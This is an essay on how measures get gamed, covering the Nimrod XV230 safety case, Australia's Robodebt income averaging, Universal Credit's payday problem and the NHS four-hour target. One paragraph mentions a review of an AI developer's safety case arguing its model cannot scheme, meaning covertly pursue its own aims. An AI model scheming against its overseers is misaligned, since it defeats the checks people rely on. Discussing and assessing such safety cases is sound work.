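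Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's Review, which attributes the loss to fuel that caught fire after touching a hot-air duct in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, though it may have leaked from a pipe coupling. The danger built up in three stages. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor, British Aerospace, added an air-conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

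### How a search for hazards became a document

The company, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod project team finished the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The three organisations' task was to identify and deal with anything that could destroy the aircraft.

The core of a safety case is a hazard log. Under the Ministry of Defence's safety management guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, each entry should show how the team evaluated a hazard and how much risk remains. It should also either recommend further action or formally accept the risk, with reasons. A closed entry should therefore mean that someone has dealt with the hazard or has good reasons to accept the risk.

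When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and, according to the Review, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

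The project team signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully or checking them in any other way. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work too, although no one at QinetiQ had read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

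At this stage, a simple program that rejected any log with open entries would have done better than the people, because it would have sent BAE's work back. In the third phase, however, the project team went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The program would then have passed H73, although the duct and the fuel pipes were still in the same places.

The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the hazard assessment had contained a mistake, according to a BBC report that a user copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they learned later. But they did have one warning in November 2004, when the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still unfinished. Haddon-Cave thought this should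 have been a "wake up call".

People missed such signs largely because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. On that assumption, a safety case only had to record what everyone already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's description of the work as an "archaeological" exercise of collecting old design records instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. Crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, might have contributed evidence of leaks that challenged this assumption, but none of them took part and very few knew that the safety case existed.

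Thirty years of flying is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A hazard with a 2 per cent chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet has about a 55 per cent chance of destroying none in 30 years. The Nimrod and its operating conditions had also changed by 2004. Its permanent refuelling equipment was about 15 years old, and the fleet had been in much heavier use since the late 1990s. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

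### Incentives, incompetence and closed entries

The ministry's team was clearly under pressure. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in about five years, along with almost constant reorganization. A former senior officer recalled that you once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 you had to be "on top of your budget, if you wanted ...". Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and a colleague gave the safety case too little attention partly because they were preoccupied with savings. He thought this helped explain their failures but did not excuse them.

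The ministry measured savings but had no comparable measure of care over the safety case, so attention went to the savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor behaves in much the same way. The pressure to spend time on savings doesn't show that anyone in the project team wanted a misleading document.

BAE's conduct is better evidence of an incentive to finish. Its staff rushed the work and cut corners, and the company knowingly let its customer believe the job was complete, presumably because it wanted the customer to treat it as complete. It is less clear whether BAE wanted to be paid, to meet a deadline or to avoid embarrassment.

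Incompetence played a part too. BAE's reports were full of errors of fact and analysis, and the ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. But incompetence doesn't explain deliberate concealment, and people at QinetiQ didn't need special skill to read a report before approving it. The direction of the errors would help distinguish incompetence from haste. People who merely lack skill should overrate some hazards and underrate others, whereas people in a hurry should mostly make mistakes that let them close an entry. The error in rating H73 did make that entry easier to close, but it is a single case, and it attracted attention because of the accident.

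The third possibility is that the format rewarded closed entries. Haddon-Cave's criticisms of military safety cases in general offer some support for this. He found that the cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors looked at the process rather than the substance. A closed entry could therefore count the same whether an engineer had moved a pipe or an official had changed a word. This could explain why the project team was content to rate H73 "Tolerable". It doesn't explain the handover, where the log correctly showed that BAE had not finished. Both the customer and the adviser could have discovered this by reading what they had received.

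The evidence is therefore stronger for incentives than for format as the cause of the safety case's failure, and poor work made matters worse. There was a Goodhart effect to the extent that BAE worked to get the safety case signed off instead of making the aircraft safer. But the assumption that the Nimrod was already safe would probably have weakened the search for hazards even without time pressure.

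In 1998 an airworthiness review team reported that the Nimrod force had too few people and was losing experience, and called for "highly attentive" management. Notes of a meeting to discuss the report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Officials demanded more evidence for this blunt but correct report than they later did for the long, mistaken safety case. The passages of the 1998 report that Haddon-Cave quotes do not mention the duct, but they accurately describe the conditions in which managers later overlooked it.

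### How the organizations responded

BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failing to follow its own procedures and apologized unreservedly (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the company as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ wanted time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

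Uncertainty about the cause of the crash does little to excuse the safety case. BAE had some grounds for doubt, because enemy forces near the crash site cut short the investigation and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The coroner and Haddon-Cave also disagreed about where the fuel had come from. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and a competent assessment of H73 would have had to consider fuel from any nearby source.

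Haddon-Cave called BAE "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Two weeks after publication, BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, appeared to dismiss the conclusions when he took questions after a lecture on ethical leadership, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologized on behalf of the ministry and the RAF, and WiredGov quotes him as accepting that "we have failed in our duty".

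### Haddon-Cave's plan to keep the method

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he did not want the armed forces to give up safety cases. He believed that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The log offers some support for this, since it contained an entry for the duct. Unlike programmers whose code lacks a necessary check, the people working on the Nimrod had a written record of the fatal problem.

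He recommended that the armed forces write short, easily understood safety cases themselves instead of paying contractors, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", because the old name encouraged authors to assume safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, had similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". In an account of the Nimrod's risks, an unassessed duct may be the most important finding, rather than an unfinished detail in an argument that the aircraft is safe.

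Diagrams can hide the difference. Many authors use Goal Structuring Notation, a chart that starts with a main claim, such as "the aircraft is safe", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts yards long, and warned that their complexity gives false comfort and that the main claim can become self-fulfilling. In Kelly's example, a box states that the team has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log. For the Nimrod, such a box would have reassured readers unless they checked BAE's log and found the open entries.

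The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement and support organization, counts the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority among the most important results. The new name did not last, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the Authority's manual on the subject, still calls the documents Air System Safety Cases, but it has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

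Earlier warnings suggest that the pitfalls are hard to avoid. In 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod, Lord Cullen published a report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that recorded similar complaints about railway safety cases. Witnesses at his inquiry described outside consultants who wrote safety cases to satisfy regulations, and auditors who followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. One former railway inspector said that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

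### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more fundamental criticism in a 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to defend the Nimrod may start with its long record, while one asked how it could catch fire is more likely to start with the hot duct and the nearest fuel pipe.

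Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, objects that Leveson gives too much space to one well-known failure. He adds that data from the North Sea oil industry do not support her doubts about offshore safety cases, and that she neither shows nor sets out to show that safety cases don't work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes a position between the two. It links confirmation bias to authors who treat the job as paperwork and write the case after the design is finished, and argues that better practice does not require new notations or tools. Starting the case earlier would at least give engineers a chance to change the design before they had to defend it.

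Developers of advanced AI models have recently adopted safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues warn them about "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that take the place of real precautions. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, whereas many AI safety cases rely on tests run just before release that find nothing dangerous. External review may help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an independent assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", and recommend external review partly because developers have conflicting incentives. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it was in no position to find gaps in the reports because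 it had not read them.

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases in general work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* finds a large literature on how to structure, review and automatically generate them, but very little research on whether they improve safety. It proposes asking what needs a safety case is supposed to meet, how it could meet them, and which research methods could show whether it does. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to explain risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This would reduce the reward for a reassuring answer.

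Accident records are a poor test of safety cases because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet loses one aircraft every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of losing none in 20 years rises only from about 37 to 61 per cent, so 20 years without a loss would be weak evidence either way. Industries also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when they are changing their equipment and management as well.

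An experiment could answer a narrower question sooner. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design with several known hazards in it, as software researchers plant errors in programs to evaluate tests. One group would argue that the system is safe, the other would explain how it might kill someone, and the researchers would count the hazards each group found. This would test Leveson's claim about confirmation bias fairly directly, but reproducing the years of budget cuts and reorganization under which the Nimrod team worked would be much harder.

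## Welfare rules fitted to automated calculation

Welfare agencies deal with far more cases than their staff can read, so they often restate an entitlement as a calculation that a computer can do with data it already has. That data may not measure what the law was meant to measure. In Australia, the calculation departed from the law, while in Britain it followed the law but gave some claimants results so arbitrary that the government's own barrister could offer no policy reason for them.

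### Fortnightly benefits and annual tax data

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. From 2015 the Department of Human Services checked past payments against the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, used *income averaging*, which divided those earnings evenly among the fortnights of the reported period and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

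Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first six months of the tax year, then loses the job and spends the next six months on benefit with no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
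| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise it to A$6,435. This person reported their income truthfully and owes nothing. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earns A$1,300 in one fortnight, hides it and earns nothing else all year averages A$50 a fortnight, too little to reduce the benefit.

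The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period. In the example, an employer who reported the exact dates of the job would have prevented the false debt, because the computer often used the employer's dates. But employers only had to report the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that stable earnings are particularly unlikely for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

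### Who had to disprove a debt

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with tax data. Each year, staff picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, then contacted the recipients and, if necessary, their employers. A discrepancy was a reason to investigate, as a gap in code coverage is supposed to be. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy the recipient did not explain was enough to create a debt.

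The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The department proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Officials seem to have assumed that so many discrepancies must add up to a lot of money, although staff had already reviewed the most promising files. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal Goodhart effect, because discrepancies indicated overpayment much less reliably once the largest were excluded.

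Recipients had to go online and correct an income figure for work they might have done five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, to push people towards the website.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Many letters probably went to old addresses. Other people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but were not warned that the computer would average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

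### Five years of legal warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, and more followed:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need legislation, but the version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required |
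| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and a departmental lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any law |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
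| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalized the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that debt as zero to avoid a ruling, but did ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November |

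The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Officials had told him that a change to the process had resolved the concerns lawyers had raised in 2014, but it had not. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

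### Refunds and compensation

The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

Robodebt cost more than it saved. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission's report, as read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, estimates that running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, or A$565 million after subtracting the savings.

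The refunds did not compensate people for the harm. A 2021 class action settlement provided A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest for some of those affected (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). Lawyers later challenged that settlement using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News also reports that some recipients had gone without food or died by suicide.

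AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive their compensation before the end of 2026. Under a law passed in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), the payments do not count as income, so they do not reduce anyone's benefits. The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

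### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The rules divide each claim into monthly *assessment periods*, which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the computer counts the wages that fall within each period. Claimants who have children or a limited capability for work can earn a *work allowance* before their benefit falls. At the time of the case described below, each further pound of earnings reduced the benefit by 63 pence.

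Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods began on the last day of each month. Her employer paid her on the last working day. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out what such a pattern produced in 2018:

| Assessment period | Paydays within it |
|---|---|
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March |
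| 31 March to 29 April | None |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April |
| 31 May to 29 June | 31 May and 29 June |
| 30 June to 30 July | None |

March 31 was a Saturday and March 30 was Good Friday, so employers paid March wages on Thursday the 29th. That was two days before the next assessment period began, so the computer counted the February and March wages together.

The higher benefit in the following period does not make up for this. Suppose that a claimant earns £800 a month, has a work allowance of £292 and would receive £1,000 with no earnings:

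| Benefit | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| First period | £680 | £176 |
| Second period | £680 | £1,000 |
| Total | £1,360 | £1,176 |

The claimant loses £184 because the second period contains no wages to set the allowance against. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a commentary on the case, Meers gives a loss of £1,168 for a year with four such shifts. That is the total of four allowances, but at 63 pence in the pound the benefit lost would be about £736. Johnson's own estimate of £500 a year is close to the £484 that the 63 pence rate gives with the 2018 allowance of £192.

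The swings also made it hard to budget. Claire Woods, who brought the case with Johnson and two others, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in others. Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work and earn more, but Woods turned down a promotion because two payments of the higher wage in one period would have ended her benefit for that month. Later she put off a career in the National Health Service because it paid on the last working day of the month, and took a job at a livestock auction that agreed to pay her in the first week.

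### The Johnson judgment and the price of an exception

A lower court had tried to solve the problem by reading the rule flexibly. Under the rule, earnings were to be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this wording allowed a wage to be moved to the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading because officials might then have to decide which month every bonus, commission or late payment belonged to, and Parliament had wanted a calculation that a computer could do.

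The claimants still won because the judges held that the government's refusal to make a specific exception for shifted paydays was irrational. The legal threshold for irrationality is very high, but the judges considered it met because the problem was common and entirely predictable, claimants could not avoid it, and it discouraged the work that Universal Credit was meant to encourage.

The government had argued that a complex system needs firm rules and that any exception would be expensive. One official estimated that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million. Another official thought that letting the computer change assessment periods would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds. Handling a case manually would take an hour and a half.

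Perhaps 85,000 claimants were affected, so the lowest cost estimate works out at £86 each, less than half of what one shifted payday cost the claimant in the example. A cost of £300 million would be about £3,500 each, which would be harder to justify. Correcting every case once by hand would take 127,500 hours. The argument therefore depended heavily on which cost estimate was right. Lady Justice Rose did not believe that a narrow exception had to be so difficult, noting that the government had already amended the rules many times without "fatally upsetting the computer".

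She also described a simpler remedy that already existed for some claimants. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the usual payday instead. Following this guidance would have kept each wage in the right period for people whose contracts specified the last day of the month, but it might not have helped those whose contracts, like Johnson's, specified the last *working* day.

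The government did not appeal, as a minister confirmed three days later in the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020). *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) took effect that November and allow officials to move one of two monthly wages to a different assessment period. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) estimates that the problem affected less than 1 per cent of working claimants and predicts no significant impact on the public sector. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the warnings about cost, although the memorandum gives no figure for changing the software.

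The new rule did little for people who had already lost money. When an MP asked about compensation in December 2020, the answer in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020) described how the government would treat such wages "in future". In one claimant's case, the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the judge later set aside four benefit decisions from 2020 as unlawful and ordered the government to make them again.

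The courts have not always intervened when an automated rule fits people's lives badly. Meers describes a later case, *Caine*, in which the judge did not find the formula for housing costs irrational, even though it failed to cover a tenant's full annual rent.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

The British and Australian rules both went wrong when someone had to turn a legal purpose into exact instructions. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) studied this step experimentally with a much simpler law, the speed limit. They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, 52 programmers then separately wrote programs that counted speeding violations and issued mock tickets. Some were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Another group received a detailed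 specification that had been through legal review.

The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every recorded speed above the limit. A passage from the paper, quoted on Slashdot, helps explain the range. The sensor produced a continuous stream of readings, and the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a whole run counted as one.

Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver exceeds the limit by two miles an hour for two stretches of five minutes each. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that treats each stretch as an offence issues two, and one that allows a margin of five miles an hour issues none. Police officers rarely have to choose explicitly between such rules, because they can't watch a driver every second.

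The legally reviewed specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences between programs. This suggests that much of the variation came from questions the law had left open, which someone with legal knowledge could settle in advance.

The programmers had no stake in the number of tickets, so their disagreements are better evidence of honest interpretation than of a Goodhart effect. But a department that kept the fines would have a reason to prefer the program that issued 600 tickets. Since several readings of the law are defensible, the department could choose the most profitable one without anyone making an obvious mistake. The experiment used one short drive and programmers without legal training, so it can't show how often real agencies do this.

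### What automation offers claimants

The case for automation is strong when the data fit the rule. For most employees, Universal Credit adjusts each month without claimants having to report wages or wait for an official's decision. The government told the Court of Appeal that lower running costs left more money for benefits, and that a payment made seven days after a period ended could reflect changes during that period. Officials can also make mistakes when they work out unusual awards by hand.

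A single program also treats identical inputs identically, whereas 52 people interpreting the same rule may not. But Woods had a sister on Universal Credit who avoided the payday problem completely because her assessment periods began on the 15th. The program applied the same rule to every set of dates and amounts received, although the sisters would reasonably have expected people with similar jobs and needs to be treated alike.

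Robodebt reduced the work of the department's staff largely by shifting it to recipients. Compliance officers had previously asked employers for missing details, using legal powers that recipients did not have. After the change, a former shop assistant might have to persuade a hostile or bankrupt employer to find five-year-old payslips. Automation reduces the demands on claimants only if the agency already has the information it needs or can get it without their help.

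Neither averaging nor counting actual receipts suits every benefit. Averaging created false debts in Australia because legal entitlement depended on need in a particular fortnight. In Britain, limited averaging would have helped Johnson, whose steady monthly wage only appeared to vary.

### How much officials knew

In both countries, it matters whether officials made an honest mistake in stating the rule or had an incentive to leave it wrong. For Universal Credit, the early evidence suggests an oversight. Ministers and officials openly discussed monthly assessment and decided not to average earnings. The Court of Appeal found nothing in the 2011 and 2012 policy papers showing that anyone had explained the payday problem to the minister.

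The government came close to preventing the problem. In January 2012 the minister wanted to let monthly-paid claimants choose periods that matched their paydays, but officials later rejected the idea. Officials also told him that the computer might be able to flag large changes in earnings, which he wanted in order to catch people who manipulated their pay. The final system included neither safeguard. Once Johnson and the others had gone to court in 2018, the government knew exactly what the rule did to them, yet it chose to defend the rule for two more years.

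In Australia, the redefinition was undisclosed from the start. The Cabinet proposal falsely said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. If it had described the change honestly, ministers would have learned that they needed a retrospective change to the law, which Parliament might have refused, and the expected savings would have been at risk.

Investigators have taken years to establish who understood this. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement, he was not convinced that the government had known from the beginning that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports his view that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

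Later evidence has made that explanation harder to apply to everyone involved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, but that does not establish that they knew nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) includes "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the scheme's unlawfulness in its opening list of subjects, but a judge can approve a settlement without deciding such allegations.

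Robodebt is therefore a much clearer Goodhart effect than the payday problem. Officials under pressure to find savings adopted an income measure that was expected to deliver them, and some hid its legal defect from people who could have stopped its use. The Royal Commission recommended that future budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. If the rules had been published in 2015, a welfare adviser could have worked out the A$26,000 example in a few minutes. But publication alone might not have been enough, since Universal Credit's rules were public from 2013 and four claimants still had to go to court over them.

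## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to ensure that a set share of emergency patients leave the emergency department within four hours of arriving, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital. The government set the share at 98 per cent and lowered it to 95 per cent in 2010. The check compares the recorded arrival and departure times and does not measure whether the diagnosis was right.

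The target was a proxy for prompt emergency care, though politicians and journalists also used it to judge the whole health service. Hospital managers had strong reasons to meet it. Until 2005, hospitals received annual ratings of zero to three stars, which Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe as "naming and shaming". Managers of poorly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Hospitals later faced fines as well. According to Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in any week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one.

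The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call such improvements dramatic but say that nobody knows how far they were genuine, because no one systematically audited the figures.

### Five ways to meet a target

Bevan and Hood list five ways in which hospitals gamed their emergency targets. The evidence for them varies:

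| Practice | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Departures cluster just before four hours | Hospital records | Well documented, but compatible with faster care |
| Managers bring in extra staff while the government is measuring | Surveys by the British Medical Association | Doctors reported it as widespread |
| Managers cancel operations over the same period | The same surveys | Doctors reported it as widespread |
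| Patients wait in ambulances outside until the department can see them in time | A report by health inspectors | Inspectors found the practice, but its link to one boy's death comes from a newspaper |
| Staff put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds | An inspection of one hospital trust | Documented there, but it served a separate 12-hour target for getting patients into a bed |

Not all of these tactics harmed emergency patients. Extra staff do shorten waits, and the complaint is that they left when the measurement ended. Cancelling operations moved the delay to other patients. Keeping people in ambulances was worse, because it kept their wait off the record and tied up vehicles that other seriously ill people might have needed.

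Personal accounts of the target are mixed. A medical student wrote that managers wanted a man with a heart attack out of the department and did not care where he went. A nurse recalled that before the target, some patients were still on trolleys when she came back the next morning.

Patient surveys give a better idea of the possible scale of misreporting. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of patients staying four hours or less, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this. Some may have misremembered, or counted time on a trolley after the official clock had stopped, but a gap of 19 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

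The cluster of departures just before the four-hour deadline is the easiest pattern to study. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a commentary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that more than 10 per cent of patients in 2011–13 left in the last ten minutes. Falsified times could produce such a cluster, and inspectors had found that a third of ambulance services "corrected" response times to bring them under their own eight-minute target. But a cluster also appears if staff hurry to finish with patients who are close to the limit.

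Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the recorded waits for signs of falsification, since these should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody has altered them. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. They also note that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If staff could easily have altered a few more recorded waits, those hospitals would presumably have avoided the fines and bad publicity. Neither argument applies to patients waiting in ambulances, since the clock started only when they entered the department.

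### Estimating the target's effect from the cluster

The target applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits beforehand, so researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. Gruber and colleagues instead used the cluster, with records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

Researchers counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval, then fitted a smooth curve to the counts before three hours and after 6 hours 40 minutes. Between those times, the curve estimates how many patients would have left without the target. The actual counts are well above the curve just before four hours and below it afterwards, and the surplus matches the shortfall. Evidently, the target led some patients to leave just before four hours who would otherwise have left later.

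Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because the patients who moved may have been sicker than those who would have left before four hours anyway. Gruber and colleagues therefore worked out how many deaths to expect from the new mixture of patients if the target had changed nothing about their care. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Patients who leave between three and four hours | Number | Expected risk of death within 30 days | Expected deaths |
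|---|---|---|---|
| Would have left then anyway | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Moved forward by the target | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

If only 24 of the 1,000 die, the risk is 2.4 per cent instead of 2.8. The difference of 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, is the estimated effect of the target. These happen to be the sizes that Gruber and colleagues found in the real data:

| Outcome | Change due to the target | Relative change |
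|---|---|---|
| Average wait, all patients | −7 minutes | −4% |
| Average wait, patients in the affected range | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Average wait, patients moved to before four hours | −59 minutes | not reported |
| Probability of admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests and scans per patient | +0.1 | +5% |
| Cost of treatment over 30 days | +£95 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
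| Deaths within a year | −0.3 percentage points | −3% |

The journal version, Gruber and colleagues' *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), gives the same headline figures for waits and deaths.

The extra admissions are a clear sign of gaming. Total time in hospital and the number of procedures did not rise significantly, so hospitals seem to have admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the four-hour target. The government still paid for their admission.

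Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 people survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. The IFS estimates about 15,000 fewer deaths, based on the smaller effect after a year. At £95 per patient, with mortality 0.3 percentage points lower, each death avoided cost about £32,000. If each survivor gained only one year, that is slightly more than the £20,000 to £30,000 the health service will normally pay for a year of life in good health. The target would be better value if survivors lived longer, and worse value if they were in poor health.

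These figures compare the target with a situation in which the deadline disappears but hospitals keep the same staff, equipment and computer systems. Many hospitals had reorganized their departments because of the target, and some had installed screens that highlighted a patient's name after three hours. The figures leave out any effects of those changes.

### Two assumptions behind the mortality estimate

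In the invented example, the result depends heavily on the 4 per cent risk for patients whom the target moved forward. If their risk without the target was really 3 per cent, the expected deaths among them would be 12 instead of 16. The expected total would then be 24, the same as the number who died, and the target would have saved nobody. The real estimate could contain such an error in two ways.

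Gruber and colleagues assume that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through, and they tested this using characteristics that treatment can't change. They found no sign of selection by age or arrival by ambulance, but they did find signs of selection by sex and past illness. The difference in sex was small. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories than expected, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

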